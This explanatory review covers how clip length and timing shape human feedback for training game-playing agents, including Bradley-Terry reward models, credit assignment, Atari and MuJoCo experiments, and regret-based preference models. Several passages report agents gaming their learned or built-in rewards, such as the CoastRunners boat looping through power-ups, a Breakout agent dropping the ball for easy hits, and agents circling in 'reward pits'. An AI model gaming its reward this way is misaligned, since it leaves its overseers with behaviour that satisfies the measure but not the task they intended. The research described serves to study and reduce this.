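# Clip length and timing in human feedback on game-agent video

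## Three ways to collect human judgments of game-agent video

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method for training a software agent on tasks for which nobody can write a good measure of success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program returns a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase total reward. With human feedback, raters instead watch video of the agent's play and judge it, and the system learns from their judgments which behaviour to reward.

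Much of the research uses video games and simulated 3D worlds, where a rater might compare two clips of a second or two each, compare two whole games, or watch one long recording and mark the moments that went well or badly. The length of play being judged affects how long each judgment takes, how precisely it identifies the actions that mattered, and how much the rater has to remember.

### Why people judge an agent's play

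Human judges can be useful even in games that keep score, because an agent can learn to raise its score without playing well. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. An agent trained on the game's points could loop forever through power-ups that gave bonus points, raising its score without ever finishing the race.

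Many tasks have no built-in score. Shah and colleagues built their competition on four tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, and chose tasks for which they expected rewards to be hard to write by hand. In one, the agent must create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. A program could perhaps detect falling water, but whether the picture is scenic would be harder to judge. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of a request "to set a cup down near you". A reward program would have to recognise every way of phrasing the request and every way of fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and determine what counts as near. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* that game designers may also want an agent to play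 in a particular style that they cannot easily turn into a formula.

Having an agent imitate demonstrations avoids some of this, but only works where people can do the task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to cover behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the movements of a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman body.

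The most direct method would be for a person to reward every action as it happens. Christiano and colleagues rule this out because it would take too much human time, as the learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that learning would stall while the system waited for each reward, and that people find it hard to give consistent numerical rewards. The usual solution is a reward model, a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgments and then supplies the rewards in the rater's place. In the design of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side. The agent plays, and a standard algorithm trains it to earn more of the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from the recorded play and sends them to a rater. It also keeps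 updating the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

### Steps, segments and episodes

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, often the image on the screen, and sends back an action. Minecraft advances 20 times a second, while Jelley and colleagues' agent received ten observations a second in Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox. An episode is one complete attempt at a task or game. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions over all or part of an episode. A segment, or clip, is a continuous stretch of a trajectory that the rater sees as a short video. Temporal granularity is the span of behaviour that one judgment covers.

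In a clip comparison, the rater sees two segments and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their raters took three to five seconds to judge the average pair.

In whole-episode comparison, raters answer the same question about two complete attempts. In the BASALT competition of Shah and colleagues, a rater reads the task description, watches videos of two agents in the same test world, and decides which did the job better. TrueSkill, a statistical system for rating players in matches, combines many of these verdicts into a score for each agent. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 edition, which also used TrueSkill to rank entries from human judgments. The organisers used these verdicts to grade finished agents. Jelley and colleagues instead trained a reward model on comparisons of whole trajectories, but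 a program generated the labels from fixed criteria.

Event marks need only one recording. DeepMind's raters browsed through five-minute episodes in which a human player gave the agent instructions, and marked the moments when the agent moved towards the current goal or away from it. They placed 14 marks per episode on average.

Two surveys of human feedback have tried to classify such formats. Kaufmann and colleagues treat granularity as one of six attributes of feedback and divide it into three levels: episode, segment and step. Coarse feedback, they argue, gives the rater more context and covers more behaviour per answer, while fine feedback is much easier to learn from but often tedious to provide. They use the label "episode" only for feedback that requires an entire episode. Comparison doesn't require one, so it forms a single class that can take any granularity and most commonly uses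 segments. They put DeepMind's marks in a separate class, "inter-temporal feedback", at the segment level. This fits how the Interactive Agents Team used the marks, although it looks odd for a click on a single instant. The team counted a positive mark as a preference for the later part of the recording over the earlier part.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four levels at which a judgment can apply: a single state (or state with its action), a segment of consecutive steps, a full episode from start state to terminal state, or the agent's behaviour in general. They call this a spectrum, with many possible levels in between, and find that comparisons are mostly made on segments or full episodes. Their table of established feedback types has no row for event marks, but their distinction between reactive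 and proactive feedback is relevant to them. Raters give reactive feedback when they answer a query and proactive feedback when they decide for themselves when to comment. With proactive feedback, the system also has to interpret the periods without comments. Two minutes without a mark could mean that the rater approved, or only that nothing worth marking happened.

A trainer can also watch the agent live and score its actions one at a time, as in the methods reviewed in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019). Zhang and colleagues note that when the agent's body has many joints, a person can hardly tell whether one action in one state was good, and finds it much easier to judge the outcome of a stretch of behaviour.

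### From a comparison to a reward

A comparison yields a choice, and the learning algorithm needs a number for every step. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. The score of a segment is its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. If the reward model assigns the reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to the observation and action at step $t$, then segment $A$ has the score $R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)$, segment $B$ likewise, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

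$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.
$$

Suppose the rewards in $A$ add up to 3 and those in $B$ to 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability is 20.1 divided by 27.5, or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so 103 and 102 would give the same result. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins.

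Training then adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the answers. The penalty for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example it is 0.31 if the rater picks $A$ and 1.31 if the rater picks $B$, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) observe in *SP3O*, a paper on learning from segment preferences, that most of the literature assumes this partial-return formula, applied to whole trajectories when raters compare those instead of segments. They also note doubts about whether people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards.

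Even a perfect fit to the comparisons does not determine the reward for each step. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), who work with a simulated off-road vehicle, explain in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips. A three-step clip with rewards of 0, 0 and 3 has the same sum as one with 1, 1 and 1, so no comparison of the whole clip can tell the two assignments apart. Nayak and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large rewards and on jumps between neighbouring steps. With equal weight on its two terms, as in their formula, the penalty is 7.5 for the uneven assignment and 1 for the even one. This keeps the learned reward smooth, but the preference for smoothness is built into the training. If the third step really did all the good, the penalty favours the wrong assignment.

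### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a trajectory earned the judgment it received. The Bradley-Terry formula by itself does nothing to solve it. When the rater picks $A$ in the example above, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the predicted reward is −0.27 for every step in $A$ and +0.27 for every step in $B$, so a decisive jump and a moment of idling in the same clip get an identical push. The network can learn to distinguish them only because similar moments appear in other clips, some of which raters prefer and some of which they reject.

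Longer clips make this harder. A five-minute episode at 15 steps a second has 4,500 steps, so a comparison of two such episodes covers 9,000. The rater's choice between them provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the model already expects one episode to win with probability 0.73, the choice provides only 0.84 bits on average. In either case, that information is all the rater provides about the 9,000 steps. Two 1.5-second clips at the same rate contain 45 steps in total, and the choice between them can also provide up to one bit. For this reason, Assmus and colleagues hold that, with binary answers, many short segments give more information than a few long ones of the same total length. However, one bit is the maximum, and a rater who cannot see any difference between two very short clips provides almost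 no information.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that full trajectories make credit assignment harder. It uses them anyway because simulated raters who judge segments by partial return give answers that do not match those of real people.

Jelley and colleagues did not need credit assignment. Their agent had to cross a small island to one of three launch pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds, or some 100 steps. The synthetic labels ranked attempts that reached the preferred pad first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached none, with shorter attempts ahead of longer ones within each group. The reward model gave each attempt a single number, and the algorithm encouraged or discouraged the whole attempt. With about 100 comparisons, a reward model initialised from the agent's own network predicted more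 than 90 per cent of held-out preferences, and the agent learned to reach the chosen pad consistently. But before the preference training, the agent had imitated 9,875 hours of human play and been fine-tuned on 300 successful runs, after which it reached one of the pads 89 per cent of the time, so the comparisons were needed only to select among things it could already do. An agent still learning each part of a five-minute task would need comparisons to provide much more guidance.

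Event marks make it easier for the algorithm to work out which actions led to good or bad results. Fourteen marks in 4,500 steps average about one every 320 steps, and each has a time and a positive or negative sign. The algorithm still has to connect a mark for picking up the right object, for example, with the earlier turn that brought the object into view.

### Time, precision and memory

The formats differ in how much of the rater's time each judgment takes, how precisely it identifies a moment in the video, and how much it depends on the rater's memory and context.

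Human time includes both watching and deciding. A pair of short clips takes three to five seconds, while two five-minute episodes at normal speed take at least five minutes if they play side by side and ten if they play one after the other. Metz and colleagues group the time demand and mental load of feedback under "ease", and report that the two typically rise together. Total effort also depends on the number of judgments, since a quick, easy judgment may cover very little play and a system may need thousands of them.

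A judgment's precision in time depends on how many steps it covers, which is about 22 for a 1.5-second clip and 4,500 for the long episode. For an event mark, precision depends on how close the rater's click is to the action that caused the event.

Judging a one-second clip takes little memory, but a judgment of five minutes of play depends on what the rater remembers. Psychologists have found that people judge a past experience more by its most intense moment and its end than by its total, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. Longer recordings do provide more context, whereas a clip that starts in the middle of the action may not show what the agent was trying to do. They can still be hard to compare. The Interactive Agents Team judged that its free-form episodes differed too much in surroundings, conversation and tasks for raters to compare two of them easily, so it had raters mark moments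 within one episode. This left raters without a second video to judge against, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that feedback on one item at a time puts a great burden on the rater to stay consistent.

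## Clips of one to two seconds: Atari and MuJoCo, 2017

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for short-clip comparison in 2017 with experiments on fifteen tasks. In eight, an agent controlled a simulated robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo and had to hop, walk, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. The other seven were Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Qbert. Every task had a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens, since a reward model could otherwise have learned the reward from the digits.

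MuJoCo clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds at 15 steps a second. Raters pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, the up arrow for a tie, and the down arrow for "can't tell".

The system discarded the pairs marked "can't tell" and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. If the reward model gives clip $A$ a probability $P$ of winning, the penalty for a tie is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-P)$. This is smallest at $P = 0.5$, so a tie pushes the two clips' sums of predicted reward together. The researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater had answered at random, because people slip even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption limits the effect of a single mistake. If the two sums differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key, the penalty is about 10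 under the plain Bradley-Terry formula. Allowing for random answers keeps the probability of either choice above 0.05, which reduces the penalty to about 3.

### Labels, hours and results

Contractors did most of the rating, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They answered 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, for a total of between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The clips covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

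With 700 labels, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with those of a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels were between 50 and 100 per cent as useful as simulated ones, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

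The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. They gave the feedback themselves, and with 900 comparisons in under an hour they trained a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

Collecting all the labels at the start did not work. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained on clips of early play, which were nothing like the later behaviour. Raters therefore have to keep judging new clips as the agent changes, so the cost of each judgment matters. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

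Riad Akrour and colleagues, in papers from 2012 and 2014, asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues calculate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each short-clip comparison took less than a tenth as long as a whole-trajectory comparison. Akrour's tasks were far simpler, and his reward models relied on features that the researchers had written by hand, so the two projects can't be compared on how much the agent learned per hour of rating.

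### Why the clips were so short

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. This implies that one comparison between two three-second clips would improve the reward model more than one comparison between two 1.5-second clips, but less than two separate comparisons between 1.5-second clips, which cover the same amount of play.

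Very short clips were inefficient because raters took a while just to understand what was going on. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length, and the researchers tried to choose the shortest clip for which this held. Cutting clips further would lose information and save hardly any time. Lengthening them would use rater time that would yield more information if spent on a new pair.

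The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is informal. Christiano and colleagues describe it in a few sentences and do not list the lengths they tried or how long raters took over each. They also used one length for all seven Atari games, although a rater may need longer to understand Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, than Pong.

The researchers ran one controlled test of clip length, replacing the clips with single time steps. The agents did much worse, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The test covered only the MuJoCo tasks because the Atari reward model needed four consecutive frames as input. The simulated rater provided 700 labels per run.

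The simulated rater compared exact rewards, which limits what the result shows about people. It had no trouble with a still image, whereas a person might not be able to tell whether a robot in mid-stride was moving forwards or falling over. The test therefore measured how much the reward model learns from a correct answer about one step, but not how hard it is to give one. The test also fixed the number of comparisons but not the amount of behaviour in them. Seven hundred pairs of single steps contain 1,400 steps, while 700 pairs of clips contain between 21,000 and 84,000. Clips did much better under these conditions, but the result gives no reason to prefer clips of 1.5 seconds to clips of five.

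### What the instructions excluded

Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before rating it because, according to the instructions, it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Playing first left them less to work out while judging each pair. Spread over 1,000 pairs, the five minutes adds 0.3 seconds per pair.

The instructions then told raters to choose the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". Raters were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent got no credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began, and as bad if the agent died during it.

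These rules exclude whatever happens before or after the clip. A clip of Breakout might end with the ball falling towards an empty corner and the paddle on the far side of the screen. The agent is about to lose the ball, but under the rules the rater should not mark the clip down, because the loss hasn't happened yet. People find this hard, since their preferences also depend on how good the final moment of a clip looks, as Assmus and colleagues note.

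The rules exist because the reward formula adds up the rewards of the steps inside the clip. If a rater penalises the Breakout clip for the coming loss, the formula can only assign the penalty to steps before the loss. The rules also leave long-term planning to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains the agent to increase its reward over a much longer stretch than one clip. If raters mark down clips in which the ball is lost, the algorithm can train the agent to move the paddle earlier. This works when the quality of play can be judged one short event at a time, as it can in most of these games. But a rater following the rules cannot penalise a pointless detour or a clumsy plan if each clip of it looks fine.

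The MuJoCo instructions also told raters how to weigh the moments within a clip. In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip near a target. Raters were to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout to one that was near for a while and then far away. A sum of rewards can express this preference if the penalty rises faster than the distance. For example, if the penalty is the squared distance, an arm that spends one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 gets a total penalty of 4, while an arm that spends both at distance 1 gets 2. Without the instruction, some raters might have judged a clip by its best or last moment, and a sum of rewards would have fitted their answers less well.

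Raters sometimes based their judgements on more than the visible result, and in some cases this helped. In the driving game Enduro, their instructions were to favour passing other cars, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their feedback outperformed the same kind of agent trained on the true reward, which rarely passed a car by chance and so had little to learn from.

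### Qbert and the order of events

Qbert was the clearest failure, as the agent trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level. In the game, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, while avoiding enemies and the pyramid's edge. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the agent may have failed because short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

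They offer this only as a possibility and report no run with longer clips that would test it. They also list general reasons why human labels might do worse than simulated ones: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of rating that concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the game. Any of these could have contributed in Qbert, and their effects can't be separated with only one human-labelled run.

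The formula also ignores the order of events within a clip. In BeamRider, a space shooter, destroying an enemy ship counts the same in the first step as in the last. Christiano and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that raters do not care when things happen in the clip, and that a discounted sum would have been just as reasonable:

$$
R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{t}\, \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A).
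$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, and the last step of a 25-step clip has a weight of $0.99^{24}$, or about 0.79. Ignoring the discount causes a tolerable error in a clip that short. In a five-minute episode of 4,500 steps, the same discount would reduce the weight of the ending to almost nothing. If a rater instead gave extra weight to late events, the error would also grow with length. Short clips therefore limit the error from assuming that raters weight all steps equally, which these experiments did not test.

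### The same clips with demonstrations, 2018

A year later, some of the same researchers returned to Atari with the same 25-step clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player and then improved it with clip comparisons. They kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration. The full schedule had 6,800 labels. At their estimate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds a label, this is about nine hours of rating. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

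Ibarz and colleagues plotted the true reward against the learned reward, summed over 25 steps and then over 1,000. In Qbert, the model trained on human labels did badly over 25 steps and did not distinguish, for example, between the agent covering one tile and covering two. Over 1,000 steps, its reward agreed well with the true reward. Hero showed a similar pattern. The errors apparently cancelled out when added over many clips.

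This weakens the case against short clips in Qbert. The clips were as short as in 2017, and Qbert was not among the games in which human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones. Conditions had changed since 2017, because demonstrations gave the agent competent play to start from and the raters more meaningful clips to compare. Still, raters could evidently judge 1.7-second clips of Qbert well enough to train a useful reward model.

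A rater's errors do not average out when they are all in the same direction. In Pong and Breakout, the human rater prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the rater's goal and the game's. Clip length may have contributed, since a 1.7-second clip can easily show a hit but may end before the resulting point. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalized deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

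The contractors had the same instruction as in 2017, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. But when Ibarz and colleagues examined the labels, they found that the rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Rewarding promising moves had helped in Enduro, but here it created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent kept circling and collecting reward for appearing to make progress.

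Short clips caused another problem in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs contained no reward in either clip, so the simulated rater could only declare a tie. Comparisons also don't show the size of a reward, because the rater gives the same answer whether a 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip or a 100-point clip. The model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to link the values in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels didn't show how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and surface with them than to keep shooting enemies.

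Ibarz and colleagues also estimated that their raters got between 5 and 10 per cent of labels wrong. They kept the 10 per cent allowance for random answers. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this allowance implies an error rate of 5 per cent on obvious pairs, the low end of their estimate. Simulated errors at these rates made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative clips were already scarce.

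### Segment lengths in current research

Researchers still commonly use short segments of fixed length. The 2017 length depended on how quickly people could judge a clip, but much of the current work uses simulated raters, which need no time to process a scene. The original reason for the length doesn't apply to that work, and only some of the papers give another.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use segments of 10 steps in small grid worlds and 32 steps in tasks such as landing a spacecraft, and give no reason for either length. Their simulated rater compares the average reward per step, whereas Christiano and colleagues used the sum. Suppose one segment is better by 0.1 at every step. With sums, the gap is 1 after 10 steps and 3.2 after 32, so the probability of preferring the better segment rises from 0.73 to 0.96. With averages, the gap is 0.1 at both lengths. Baur and colleagues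 multiply it by 5, which gives a probability of 0.62. Longer segments therefore don't make their simulated rater any surer of a steady difference, though they probably would make people surer.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used segments of 200 steps and of 25. The researchers chose 25 so that 400 segments would total 10,000 steps, the amount of reward-labelled data that rival methods received. A simulated rater made 2,000 comparisons in each set-up, so the results are roughly comparable. With the shorter segments, the average score rose by 4 per cent on the running robot Cheetah, and fell by 2 per cent on a four-legged robot, 8 per cent on a two-legged walker and 12 per cent in a maze. These changes are small given that the segments were an eighth as long and came from a much smaller pool of footage. They fit the 2017 finding that each extra frame adds less than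 the one before. However, the agent had already trained on five million steps of unlabelled behaviour, so it depended less on the comparisons than the 2017 agents did.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests segment length directly, comparing its default of 50 steps with 35 steps and a single step on a version of Cheetah with two competing goals. Each simulated rater answered 300 queries whatever the length. Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which segments the rater sees. However, their budget limits the number of queries, not how much the rater watches. A human rater would have to watch 30,000 steps in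 300 pairs of 50-step segments, but only 600 in 300 pairs of single steps. The experiment therefore supports the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip, but does not test the finding that they help less per frame.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) covers a wider range of segment lengths, from 1 to 20 steps, also with simulated answers. Longer segments clearly improved the result in one experiment and made no difference in another, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how the preferences are simulated.

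The learning algorithm can also use a different segment length from the one a rater sees. In *PAWS* (2026), researchers trained a network on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then used its output to improve the agent in pieces of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. The agent's success rate fell with each shorter length. The comparisons were the same throughout, so this result concerns how an algorithm should use its labels, not what a rater should watch. Of these researchers, Assmus and colleagues go furthest in justifying a length, using an error bound to argue against both very short and very long segments.

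Segment lengths given in steps are hard to relate to human raters because the viewing time depends on the step rate. The MuJoCo robots of 2017 ran at between 10 and 40 steps a second, so a 50-step segment lasts between 1.25 and 5 seconds, and a 200-step segment between 5 and 20. That difference matters to a person but not to a program. Segment lengths also vary widely between collections of human labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reused two existing collections unchanged for its tests with real people's preferences. One has 200 pairs of 25-step segments of a robot arm pressing a button, and the other has 100 pairs of 100-step segments of a robot hand turning a pen.

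## What raters assume about the play after a clip ends

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in a clip. Without that rule, people may also consider where the clip leaves the agent. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues argue that raters judge the quality of decisions rather than the sum of rewards. They compare a car that has just escaped a crash with only a scrape against a brick wall to one that is still undamaged but speeding towards the wall. The first car has the lower reward so far, but most people would probably say it was driven better.

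### Partial return and regret

Under the usual assumption, a rater compares the partial returns $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare regret instead, meaning how far the actions in a clip fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that a perfect player would collect from state $s$ until the task ends. If chance plays no part in the game, a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ has the regret

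$$
\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0^A) - \left[ R(A) + V^*(s_k^A) \right].
$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned when the clip began. The bracket is what it did earn plus what it can still earn. Perfect play has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it. The rater then prefers $A$ with the probability

$$
P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.
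$$

In games of chance, the regret of a step is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $Q^*$ is the average total reward from taking action $a_t$ and playing perfectly afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

A delivery van moves on a grid, with a reward of −1 for each move. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the task. Two three-move clips start at the same place, four moves from the destination. In clip $A$ the van drives towards the destination and stops one move short of it. In clip $B$ it drives the other way and stops beside a sheep, seven moves from the destination. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so under the partial return model each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

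At the start, a perfect driver could earn 47, from three moves at −1 each and then the reward of 50. At the end of $A$, the van can still earn 50, so $A$'s regret is $47 - (-3 + 50) = 0$. At the end of $B$, it can earn 44, so $B$'s regret is $47 - (-3 + 44) = 6$. The regret model therefore gives a probability of 0.998 that a rater prefers $A$.

The sheep doesn't affect this result, because a perfect driver would turn round. If the van were skidding and certain to hit the sheep, $V^*$ at the end of $B$ would be −50 and the regret would be 100.

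Now suppose the van in $B$ turns round after its third move and drives to the destination. The table compares the two models as the clips get longer.

| Moves shown | Partial return: $R(A) - R(B)$ | Regret: $\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 51 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |

For the first three moves, partial return is the same for good and bad driving. At four moves it exaggerates the difference, since only $A$ has reached the destination. The models agree once both clips run to the end of the task. Knox and colleagues show that the models always agree when two clips start in the same state and finish the task, provided the task involves no randomness. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for short clips, which leave out most of the consequences of the moves they show, but little for whole episodes that start in the same state.

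### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a van like this one on a ten-by-ten map. The map also had brick roads that cost 2 per move, roadblocks that cost an extra 1, and coins worth 1. Participants recruited online learned these values as sums of money, practised on small maps, and drove two rounds on the map itself. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, choosing the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell".

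The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe people who understood the rewards well, but raters of an unfamiliar video game may not understand its rewards as well.

The researchers listed every possible three-move segment and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled pairs that differed by varying amounts in partial return and in how much the van's position had improved, and deliberately included many on which the two models disagree. In a second round, they added pairs in which only one clip finished the task or the two clips finished at different times. They did this only to help the partial-return model, which had learned badly from the first round.

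Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. The average penalty per answer was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer the person gave. Regret's improvement over a coin toss was more than 1.5 times that of partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

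The researchers also fitted a formula with a free weight for each part of regret. With the weight on reward inside the clip set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the final position and −0.53 for the value of the starting position. Pure regret would have weights of 1 and −1, and partial return would have 0 for both. Participants therefore gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward it earned during the clip, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

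### What equal clips leave out

When the researchers trained reward models on roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the other model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

This depended on the second round of pairs. When trained on the first round alone, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. In the first round, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended. Adding 2 to the reward for every move therefore raises both clips' total rewards by the same amount and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But it also turns a penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, which makes driving around forever the best plan. Pairs in which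 one clip finishes early show whether an extra move lowers or raises the total reward, and removing only those pairs brought the score back down to −12.7.

This problem affects any task that can end early. Knox and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often force all episodes to have the same length. The problem also means that the gap in driving scores overstates how much better regret describes people's preferences. When the researchers took the rewards learned from the full data and tried them on 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the models.

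### Changing the raters instead of the formula

If raters don't judge as the algorithm assumes, researchers can change the algorithm or try to change how the raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again using three-move clips of the van. They tried to steer some participants towards judging by partial return and others towards judging by regret, and compared each group with a control group.

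In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's score or its regret but were not told to use the number. This display is possible only when the true reward is already known. In the second, participants learned to work out one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it. In a variant, they trained on the van but rated clips of a spaceship with different rewards. In the last experiment, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

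The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each model, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
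| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All four gains for partial return were statistically significant. For regret, the only significant effects came from showing raters the quantity and from training them in the same game. But the tests count answers rather than people, and with nine or ten people in a group, a few unusual raters could shift the result.

In the last three experiments, most pairs showed random moves from a shared starting point rather than moves chosen because the models disagreed. The choices of untrained raters in the control groups still matched regret 13 to 15 percentage points more often than partial return. Part of that gap may come from ties, since three-move clips often have equal partial returns.

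People can learn to judge by partial return, but they don't find it natural. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants taught the partial-return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while those taught regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3. The question about immediate outcomes resembles the 2017 instruction to judge only what is visible. About a third of the answers to it still did not match partial return, so such an instruction probably makes raters look ahead less without stopping them entirely.

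More consistent answers did not always produce a better reward model. Training people to follow partial return in the van game raised the match between their answers and partial return by 22 points, yet the rewards learned from those answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model, which makes it hard to tell whether an extra move adds or subtracts reward. Changing only the question improved the learned rewards for both models. It also takes the least time, since participants took about twice as long to complete the study when it included training.

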